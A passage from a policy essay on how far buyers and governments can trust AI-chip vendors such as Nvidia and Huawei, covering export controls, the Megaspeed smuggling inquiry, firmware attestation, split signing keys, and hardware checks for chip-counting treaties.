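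American rules depend first on which country has jurisdiction over the vendor. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in June 2024, it cited Russia's legal power over the company and the company's ability to install malicious software or withhold updates. It did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done either, and Kaspersky complained that its offer to let outsiders verify its updates had made no difference. A separate law bars federal agencies from buying certain products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, starting in December 2027. Neither rule covers who holds an American vendor's signing keys, although other federal purchasing rules set some security standards.

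China's reviewers consider, among other things, whether politics or a trade dispute could cut off supply. Any buyer could usefully apply the same test, particularly to chips that need a foreign government's licence to run. But the reviews can be opaque. In May 2023 the regulator announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical findings, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers found anything.

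In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A technical review could not change the outcome under such a rule. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so the guidance is poor evidence about whether foreign chips are safe.

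### Whether nationality should decide

Supporters of country-based rules argue that a rival state's legal power over a vendor outweighs any technical finding, because one update can make a clean product dangerous. The British reports on Huawei give this argument some support. If a centre examines each product every two years, its latest result is a year old on average, and the vendor may have shipped many updates since.

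But the argument holds only if the vendor can change the product on its own. If the owner can hold back each update until someone has examined it, an order to the vendor no longer automatically changes the chip. The owner would still be exposed to anything the vendor designed into the hardware from the start, which is what inspectors are least likely to find.

Opponents reply that nationality is a poor proxy for risk, and that relying on it spares domestic vendors scrutiny. A Western government's ban on rival states' vendors would have allowed both Crypto AG and Juniper. (Checking that Juniper's shipped code matched its source probably wouldn't have helped, because the intruders seem to have changed the source. A record of who approved each change might have helped.) But a vendor's home law still matters, because a vendor that can challenge a government order in court is safer than one that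 can't.

An invented comparison shows how much depends on the use. A government is choosing between a careful vendor from a rival state and a careless domestic one:

| Chance per year | Careful foreign vendor | Careless domestic vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's government orders sabotage | 1% | 0.1% |
| An outsider breaks in | 2% | 8% |

The foreign vendor adds 0.9 percentage points of sabotage risk, and the domestic one adds 6 points of break-in risk. The domestic vendor is the better choice only if sabotage would do more than about 6.7 times (6 ÷ 0.9) as much damage as a break-in. A coordinated shutdown of a military data centre during a crisis could easily be that bad, but sabotage of a university's research cluster would probably destroy some weeks of work. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but an official who wants a ban should be able to argue that the damage would be large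 enough to justify it.

The damage also depends on how long the buyer would be stuck with the equipment. In Britain, many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's normal support. Even with Huawei's help, replacement work began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem, and 25% of the boards still needed work at the end of 2020. By then, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the boards, and the other 23% had reached the end of their supported life.

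The EU's draft would have given mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers, and member states wanted a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that forced removal could use up the money for new networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in the subject, but the operators' worry about cost is reasonable.

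AI chips sit in a few buildings, so physically replacing them would be quicker than replacing equipment on thousands of masts. The buyer would still need another vendor with chips to sell, and software that runs on those chips.

A country rule is therefore better when a shutdown would be disastrous, the vendor controls updates, replacement would take years, and a supplier under a friendlier government exists. When the owner controls updates or could switch quickly, the nine questions lead to a better decision because the answers can show that the foreign vendor is safer. A government that uses a country rule should still ask these questions of the vendors that pass it, since excluding a rival state doesn't protect against thieves, corrupt employees or careless engineers.

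The Malaysian company has no domestic vendor of advanced AI chips. If its only options are American and Chinese chips, a rule against foreign vendors would exclude both, and a rule against rival states would require Malaysia to decide which of the two countries is its rival. The company could buy 500 chips from each country so that neither government could shut down more than half of them. But if it ran its most valuable model on both sets, spying would be easier because either vendor's chips could leak the model.

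## The same questions put to Nvidia and Huawei

If the Malaysian company has to choose between American and Chinese chips, its most likely candidates are Nvidia and Huawei, which sells AI chips under the name Ascend. The table covers the nine questions for both vendors and labels each answer "documented", "claimed" or "unknown". A documented answer is one that outsiders can check against a published record, while a claimed answer rests on the vendor's word. "Unknown" means that the buyer would need to get evidence before relying on the answer, not that the vendor has published nothing or that its chips are insecure.

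| Question | Nvidia | Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing keys? | Documented: Nvidia signs the firmware. Unknown: how it guards the keys | Unknown |
| Who can push firmware, and can the owner refuse? | Documented: the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia signed. Unknown: how long a chip without updates keeps passing | Unknown |
| What may outsiders inspect? | Documented: some driver code and the Fleet Intelligence agent | Documented for telecoms equipment in Britain; unknown for Ascend |
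| Does the inspected code match the shipped code? | Unknown for the chip's firmware | Documented for eight telecoms builds; unknown for Ascend |
| Which laws bind the firm? | Documented: American law | Documented: Chinese law |
| What does it earn from a false or lax report? | Partly documented, through one large customer | Unknown |
| How does it guard against insiders? | Claimed: new posts and reporting lines. Documented: a serious lapse at the top | Unknown |
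| How has it handled past flaws? | Documented: outside researchers report flaws to it. Unknown: how soon customers install the repairs | Documented for telecoms equipment, and poor; unknown for Ascend |
| How fast could it be replaced? | Unknown until the buyer tries its own work on other chips | Unknown until the buyer tries its own work on other chips |

Nvidia has more documented answers and more documented failures than Huawei, partly because Congress, prosecutors and reporters have been examining its sales. The gaps in Huawei's column are not evidence of a clean record.

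### A seller that checks its own sales

Nvidia earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up, and it can lose a customer if it checks thoroughly. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator John Kennedy put Nvidia's profit margin at 75% on the chips it sold to one large customer, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. If he was right, 50,000 chips at the $30,000 to $40,000 each assumed earlier would earn Nvidia $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion in profit, minus any share of the price that went to server makers.

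The customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, and 50,000 is the number of chips that Nvidia left out when it counted Megaspeed's stock. A Bloomberg report, carried as The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, tells the story in some detail:

- Nvidia told US officials that it had visited 12 facilities, which belonged to eight companies in three countries, and sent BIS its inventory checks.
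- In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.
- Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found it about 50,000 chips short.
- In December 2025 Nvidia replied that it had since checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it had found.
- Two of the eight data-centre operators said that they didn't have Megaspeed's hardware at all, and Nvidia declined to comment on this.

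None of this proves that the 50,000 chips went to China, and Nvidia says they didn't. Nvidia's mistake could also have been honest, for example if its staff visited only the sites that Megaspeed listed. But BIS can see how unreliable the count was without knowing the motive. The count was off by five times the 10,000 chips that Petrie treats as dangerous, and journalists showed this using customs data.

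Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, nevertheless said in autumn 2026 that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). He was less confident before the Senate a few weeks later. He testified that computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times). Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have confirmed the count either, because chips in boxes can't answer a challenge.

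The Commerce and Justice departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. According to The Business Times, Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. The imports suggest that a no-sell list is of limited use if server makers can still sell to the companies on it. They don't show that Nvidia broke its own rule, because server makers may have bought the processors before the ban.

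Nvidia arguably has more to lose from smuggling than to gain. Lau and colleagues report that it lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, several hundred times the profit estimated above, in the days after Huang resigned in November 2026. The board reinstated him 11 days later. But investors were reacting to much more than a bad inventory, and the loss came only after outsiders had made the affair public. A company that wants to avoid a scandal can check its customers carefully, but it can also choose not to look closely.

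### What Nvidia has said about diversion and tracking

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted by Transformer. In a November 2025 interview he again claimed that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that when senators read this back to him, he answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time hadn't led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, which is a much narrower claim. Huang also testified that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since some time in 2024, so in November 2025 he knew that the question was still open.

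By October 2026 Nvidia was arguing that diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That December, Huang conceded to the Senate that smuggling had occurred but maintained that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed.

Nvidia's statements about tracking are harder to reconcile. Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had called the Chip Security Act's location requirement impossible to meet without entirely new technology, and had said the tracking would be easy to spoof even then (relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded that of course they could do it. He adds that they never put this in writing. Infobae notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests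 for comment.

Foster is recalling private conversations about his own bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia built such software and then required some customers to use it, which supports his account.

Nvidia may have meant different things on the two occasions, since a rough estimate of which country a chip is in is far easier to build than a check that a determined smuggler can't fool. But if location checks are as easy to spoof as Nvidia told Congress, a pass from Fleet Intelligence is weak evidence, and if they aren't, Nvidia misinformed the people writing the law. Nvidia should tell BIS which of these is true, and BIS should have someone else test the answer.

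The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so it matters who judges feasibility. Commerce will be tempted to ask Nvidia, which has often opposed stricter rules. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the effort.

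Nvidia also took part in writing the conditions for selling its H200 chips to China. A House committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, says that Commerce showed Nvidia the proposed conditions. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for their views, and Teter joined a call with US agencies to pass these on (Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview*, 2026). The conditions were supposed to constrain the same customers Nvidia consulted, although consulting customers on contract terms is ordinary business and BIS calls it routine to work with companies on licence conditions.

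### Insiders at the top

Most insider controls guard against a junior employee who steals a key, but the events of November 2026 concerned the chief executive. A threat model should separate what he has admitted from what others allege.

According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Huang testified that he had an affair from late 2024 to early 2026 with Alice Huang (no relation), then a senior figure at Megaspeed, and that he didn't volunteer it to the board. He didn't report it to the government either. The affair overlapped with Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed and its decision to stop selling to the company.

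US officials have accused Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Reuters couldn't reach her for comment. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the attorney general said in November that investigators hadn't reached a conclusion, and CNN found that officials disagreed about the evidence. Jensen Huang testified that he didn't believe she was a spy and that he gave her no sensitive information about Nvidia.

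Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and denies diverting chips. It says Singapore's investigation ended in 2026 with no adverse action against it. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, an administrative decision that restricts exports to the company but is not a conviction. Nvidia has received subpoenas from the Justice Department, although a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that it isn't viewed as a target (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

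None of these reports alleges that anyone misused a signing key or altered a chip. A relying party can leave the question of espionage to investigators, because the admitted facts are serious enough to matter without it. The most powerful person at Nvidia had an undisclosed relationship with a senior figure at a customer under government investigation, and Nvidia's controls didn't bring it to the board's attention. Nvidia's safeguards should therefore prevent anyone acting alone, including the chief executive, from getting code signed or a certificate issued.

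It's also unclear who was running export compliance. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Jensen Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, and that Teter then told the same committees "it really wasn't him".

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November was partly a response to this. The company created the post of chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, who will lead a team of former government officials (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*). It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The board has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

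The reporting lines are less encouraging. On 23 November Nvidia said that its compliance chief would report to a board committee, but a week later it said the compliance chief would report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The chief security officer and the new vice president will report to Huang. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the compliance role to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

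This judgment may be too harsh, since nobody has filled the post yet, but the arrangement looks better suited to catching a dishonest salesman than a compromised chief executive. The measures should stay in the "claimed" column until an outsider tests them. In a good test, a hired insider with the apparent backing of the chief executive would try to get a false certificate issued.

### What a buyer would have to ask about Ascend

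Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, writes in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He was arguing against the chip bills and gives no source, so the number should be treated as a claim. It covers only China, so a buyer in Malaysia can't tell from it how many data centres outside China run Ascend chips or whether any of them have had trouble with the chips.

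Huawei's researchers have at least worked on attestation. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a paper from Huawei's research centre in Zurich, describes a protected mode in which an Ascend chip would keep models and data encrypted and attest to the tasks it runs. The paper shows that Huawei has people who understand the problem, but it isn't evidence about the chips Huawei sells, and it comes from the vendor itself.

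Britain's inspections don't fill the gap, because they covered telecoms equipment, but their results are a reason to ask Huawei for more than a written assurance. A buyer would want Huawei to supply:

- the chain of start-up checks, and the name of whoever can sign the first code that runs;
- a way to verify an attestation, including the certificate and the reference values, without contacting Huawei;
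- a full list of what the server's management controller can do over a network;
- an independent laboratory's complete report on the chip model and firmware version on offer.

The third item is easy to overlook. Servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. An attestation from the AI chip may not cover that computer, so a buyer could have a sound chip in a server that somebody else controls. This also applies to Nvidia chips, which are often installed in servers made by other companies.

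Buyers also have to consider American law. In May 2025 BIS warned in guidance that Chinese advanced chips, including three Ascend models, had probably been made in breach of US export controls, so using them without authorisation could itself be a violation. BIS first said this applied "anywhere in the world", then removed those words. The guidance exempted people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test it. An independent laboratory could therefore examine an Ascend chip with less legal risk than a company that runs its business on one, although both should check whether BIS has since changed its position.

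### Who can rely on which report

| Relying party | Report it can use | Decision the report supports | Further check | Higher-ranked vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency checking exports | Nvidia's attestation, plus a reply time that the chip's holder didn't measure | Which sites to visit first | Customs records and random inspections | Nvidia |
| Chinese operator of US chips | Nvidia's attestation | Whether to accept a delivery | Inspection of the server, and control of its network and updates | Huawei |
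| Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates | Nvidia's attestation and location report | Showing Washington that the chips are still there | A trial of refusing updates, and laboratory tests of both vendors | Depends on the main fear |
| Two states checking a treaty | Both vendors' reports, as declarations only | What goes on the first inventory | Joint inspection, and evidence that doesn't come from chips | Neither |

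**A US agency.** BIS has little use for a report from Huawei, whose chips it doesn't license for export. It can use Nvidia's attestation to confirm that a listed chip is still working, and a well-measured reply time to rule out that the chip is in mainland China. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Blackwell chips can attest, so if the customer had been required to keep each one responding, BIS could have noticed months earlier that they had stopped, unless someone had copied the keys.

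But BIS shouldn't close an investigation of a large customer because Nvidia says all the chips are accounted for. It should compare Nvidia's figures with customs records, as Bloomberg did, and choose for itself which serial numbers to inspect. To find out who rents the chips, it would do better to use the cloud companies' own records, which may be about to improve. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had verbally told cloud companies to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but companies that follow such a rule will have to keep track of their Chinese customers, and BIS could ask to see the figures.

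The argument so far for BIS trusting Nvidia has been that BIS can question and punish an American company. People familiar with the Megaspeed case told Bloomberg that this power was weaker than it looked. In 2025 Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees export controls, about the case. Nvidia says Teter didn't know about the case at the time. In the following weeks, these people said, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. A BIS spokesperson said the agency does all its enforcement "strictly by the book". If the anonymous accounts are right, BIS staff may not be free to ask for the raw evidence from chips, so the agency needs to receive it automatically.

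**A Chinese operator of US chips.** Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. It still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, so many lawful operators have a decision to make.

Such an operator can use an attestation to check that nobody has changed the firmware since it left Nvidia, but not to rule out a hidden function. To limit the damage from such a function, the operator could keep the machines off the internet, check the boards for added devices, and hold back updates until its own engineers have examined them. The operator already knows where its chips are, so a location report only gives others a record of it.

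Here the ranking reverses. The operator already has to obey Chinese law, so buying from Huawei adds little to what the Chinese government can demand of it, whereas buying from Nvidia brings in a second government. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Huang telling the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy" and Nvidia must comply fully. That statement, like Nvidia's new team of former officials, would reassure BIS but not a data-centre manager in Shenzhen.

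But Huawei's advantage applies only to the risk from the United States. An operator worried about thieves or bad engineering still needs the evidence on Ascend listed as unknown in the table, and should not put its most valuable models on either vendor's chips until it has tested those chips.

For a buyer in a third country, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, either vendor adds a foreign government to worry about. The buyer may not be free to choose between them. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA stringe sul contrabbando di GPU* also reports a halt in server shipments to the first four countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for the Emirati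 company G42, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Chip reports are therefore partly a condition of G42 getting the chips.

Nvidia's reports are good enough to help an honest owner show Washington that it still has what it bought. They don't help determine whether Washington can spy on the owner or cut it off, and even who receives the data is unclear. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, wrote that Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia describes the software as sending readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The buyer should get this settled in writing and then monitor the traffic leaving its network.

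Nvidia ranks higher for a buyer that mainly wants evidence it can examine. Huawei ranks higher for a buyer that mainly fears the United States will cut off its supply, provided that Huawei's chips pass a laboratory's tests and that the buyer wouldn't lose access to American technology under the BIS guidance by using them. A cloud company renting out ordinary computing could reasonably accept either risk. Neither vendor's reports are sufficient for a ministry that wants to run secret work, because each vendor could change its chips with a signed update and neither has shown that an owner can refuse an update and still pass the checks.

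**Two states checking a treaty.** If the United States and China agreed to declare their advanced chips, China would have to rely on reports from Nvidia about chips in Texas, and the United States on reports from Huawei about chips in Guizhou. Each side would be trusting a company that the other government can give orders to, and careful engineering couldn't fix that. The vendors' records would still be useful as a first declaration, because an inspector needs a list to compare with what is in the buildings. But neither state should clear or accuse the other based on them.

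The counts would also need to be very accurate. If Huawei really shipped 572,000 accelerators in six months, 10,000 hidden chips would be only about 1.7% of them. Nvidia's count for a single customer was off by 50,000. A real treaty would also have to weight chips by performance, since an Ascend chip and a Blackwell chip aren't equivalent.

Random inspection would catch some kinds of cheating by checking only a small sample. If China declared all 572,000 chips and then moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 170 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample wouldn't reveal chips that Huawei had left off the list, so inspectors would also need figures from another source, such as the factory's output.

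## Reducing what has to be taken on trust

Nvidia and Huawei can each change their chips with a signed update, and today a buyer has to trust them not to abuse this. Some remedies would work with chips already in use, while others need a new generation of chips or years of research. Each remedy weakens some adversaries, but most also require trusting someone new.

### Measures for chips already in use

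The quickest measure is to use a verifier that the vendor doesn't run. BIS and the Malaysian company could each run one, or agree on a laboratory that neither controls. Two verifiers that apply the same policy to the same signed evidence should produce the same result, so a disagreement would indicate a fault or a dishonest operator. But both would still depend on the vendor's certificates and reference values.

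Treaty partners would find it harder to agree on who runs the verifier. Baker and colleagues note that a state may trust a third party more than it trusts its rival not to steal information or sabotage equipment, but a third party could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

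A public log of firmware releases would stop a vendor from quietly sending special firmware to one customer. The vendor would have to add the fingerprint of every release to the log, and verifiers would reject any firmware that wasn't on it. The log's software builds a tree of hashes by hashing the fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash at the top represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, so the vendor couldn't do so unnoticed. Proving that a release is among a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million. Google's Chrome browser has required similar logs for new website certificates since 2018.

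The log's operator could still show different lists to different people, so several independent organisations should compare and sign the top hash. A log also can't reveal a harmful function in a file that every customer receives. But if the vendor had to deposit the file as well as its fingerprint, researchers could study it years later, and a government that ordered a backdoor would leave permanent evidence. Logging device certificates would also help against corrupt employees. If the log held 1,000,100 certificates but the factory had made only 1,000,000 chips, the 100 extra certificates would need an explanation.

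An owner's right to delay firmware updates depends on verifiers continuing to accept the old version. Under a 60-day rule, for example, they would accept it for 60 days after a new version came out, while a laboratory inspected the new one.

BIS has good reason to dislike this rule, because an owner who learned of a flaw in the old firmware would have 60 days to use it to forge reports. A reasonable compromise would shorten the delay to a week when the laboratory confirms that a release fixes a flaw in attestation. Without that confirmation, a government could get the shorter delay for a backdoor by labeling it an urgent fix.

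Finally, the owner can inspect the reporting software and limit what it sends. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, so a buyer can build its own copy and route the reports through a gateway that caps the traffic. Baker and colleagues propose similar physical limits for separate monitoring devices. If each of 1,000 chips may send 10 kilobytes a day, the site sends at most 10 megabytes a day, and stealing a one-terabyte AI model would take about 270 years.

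The cap protects the model well, but it wouldn't stop the theft of an encryption key, which would fit in a single message. It also works only if the chips have no other way to send data out, and a cloud company's chips constantly answer customers over the internet.

### Roots of trust that anyone can read

A published design for the root of trust would let outsiders look for flaws and hidden functions in the part of the chip that holds the device key. The two best-known projects to publish such designs are OpenTitan and Caliptra. Microsoft says it established Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. Vendors can build Caliptra into larger data-centre chips, including GPUs. The project publishes its specification, the code that describes the circuit, and the firmware, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts it.

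CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the circuit code on 15 October 2025. Microsoft says this version supports "ownership transfer for owner-endorsed code integrity", which should let a machine's new owner add its own approval to the code the chip starts with. The hardware could then help enforce the owner's right to delay updates.

It is harder to establish which AI chips contain an open root of trust. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written after the 2022 launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the processors, networking chips and storage controllers supplied to their data centres. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that cloud companies are increasingly embedding it. Neither claim is about a particular AI chip.

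Names can also mislead buyers about which root of trust a chip contains. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, an article on Google's research site, describes Google's TPU v5p, an AI chip, as backed by Titan, which is Google's own root of trust and separate from the open-source OpenTitan project. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but that doesn't show that a given Nvidia GPU contains it. A buyer should ask which root of trust the exact model contains and get the answer in writing.

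Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that an open root of trust is properly connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. Even with an open root of trust, the vendor could hide functions elsewhere on the chip and would normally sign the firmware.

Foreign governments may also worry about who controls the design. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip, but the four founding companies, all American, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese engineer could therefore read the whole design but have little influence over the next version.

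Publishing a design doesn't reveal whether the factory copied the device key. Bellemare favours a circuit called a physically unclonable function, which derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences every time the chip powers on. The factory can't choose or predict those differences, and no key is stored for someone to read under a microscope. Simple versions are already common in internet-connected devices. But a malicious factory could alter the circuit to leak the key after deriving it, and Bellemare says the method's security limits need more study.

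### Signing keys that nobody holds alone

Splitting the vendor's signing key among several parties means that no single company or government can sign firmware alone.

A two-of-three split can be made with a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each party gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One party alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

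Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock. They also let two parties produce a signature together without assembling the key on any computer, which could keep a copy. The result is an ordinary signature, so the chip doesn't need new circuits to check it.

Imagine that Nvidia holds one share, a laboratory in Germany another, and a laboratory in Singapore the third:

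| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| A thief steals one share | The thief can't sign, and the holders can issue new shares |
| The US government orders Nvidia to sign a backdoor | Nvidia can't comply unless a laboratory helps |
| One laboratory is offline or refuses to sign | The others can still release a security fix |
| Hackers break into two of the three | They can sign anything |
| Two shares are lost | The chips can never receive another update |
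| The laboratories sign without looking | Nvidia is effectively signing alone again |

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but makes it more likely that lost shares will prevent signing. Suppose that in any year each holder has a 5% chance of a break-in and, separately, a 5% chance of losing its share. With a two-of-three split, the chance that at least two holders are broken into, which would allow forgery, is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least two lose their shares, which would prevent signing, is the same.

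| Arrangement | Chance of forged firmware | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

These figures assume that the failures are independent. If all three holders keep their shares in the same model of security device, one flaw in that device could expose them all. Two laboratories in the same country could receive the same secret order.

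A two-of-three split may not satisfy treaty partners either. If the United States, China and a neutral body each held a share, either government could sign with the neutral body over the other's objection. Requiring both governments' signatures would prevent that, but each could then block every security fix.

Splitting the key has a further weakness on existing chips. Nvidia already holds the whole key, so everyone would have to trust it to destroy the original and any backups. The split is much more convincing if the parties generate a new key together and the vendor builds chips that accept only that key, but this means waiting for a new generation of chips. Baker and colleagues also think that a secure way to revoke keys is necessary where the verifier doesn't trust the designer.

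### Checking the chip from outside

With all of these measures, the AI chip still reports on itself. Baker and colleagues make a case for moving the verification to separate hardware. When one chip both runs AI models and checks their use, commercial pressure favours speed and an early release over security. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

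A separate device could be much simpler, come from a supplier that both sides accept, and attach to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, records a random sample of the data passing between machines, so inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Other devices measure power or heat.

The owner would reasonably fear that such a device is a spying tool. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides use the same simple, published design. The owner could scan the devices and take some apart, while the inspecting side would put them in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly examine a sample.

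Taking devices apart protects better against widespread sabotage than against spying, which may need only one rigged device. Dismantling 100 of 1,000 devices at random would almost certainly reveal the rigging if 50 were rigged, but would have only a 10% chance of finding a single rigged device. The owner therefore also needs to keep the devices off the internet and limit what data inspectors take away.

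### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed version of this idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which pairs an AI chip with a secure processor that can check or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detects tampering. This protects better than a tamper-evident seal, but a faulty sensor could trigger it and destroy an honest owner's $30,000 chip.

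*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes starting from existing technology, and suggests proving how many operations went into training a model as an early target. Its options for the processor differ a good deal in whom they leave the buyer trusting:

- Developers could repurpose a processor already inside the AI hardware through a firmware update. This might be the quickest option, but the vendor would normally have to sign the update.
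- They could extend Caliptra or OpenTitan and build the result into a future AI chip. Outsiders could read the design, but the vendor and its factory would still make it.
- They could put the same open design on a separate chip. A different company could then make it, so this option does most to remove the AI chip's vendor from the list of people to trust.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Producing it for millions of chips would take longer. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms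 more broadly.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that separate hardware has serious drawbacks. A tap would reveal the most between individual AI chips, but Nvidia's connections there are hard to tap because they are proprietary and carry around a terabyte per second. Connections between servers are about ten times slower and easier to tap, but they reveal less. Encryption can also hide the data from the tap unless the owner shares a key.

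Measurements from outside are imprecise as well. If power meters accounted for the work of a million chips only to within 5%, an owner could hide the work of 50,000, which is five times Petrie's threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore think these methods best suit the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make it possible to do serious harm with fewer chips.

A device can also restrict traffic without analyzing its contents. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' text questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, although inspectors would need physical access. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make the restriction less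 effective.

The case for separate devices is strong for treaties, where neither side can trust the other's vendor. It is weaker for BIS, which can already get fairly good evidence from American chips and would have to install and guard thousands of extra devices in foreign buildings.

### Looking inside finished chips

Verification hardware, whether or not it is separate from the AI chip, is made in a factory, where someone could change the circuit. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes the best-known public test of whether inspectors would notice. The researchers had both the design files and finished chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer and generally finer technology.

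The researchers prepared the chips with chemicals and machinery, took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell, a small block of logic, with the design. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files, and the others searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older generations. It missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can obscure a whole row of cells. It also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million.

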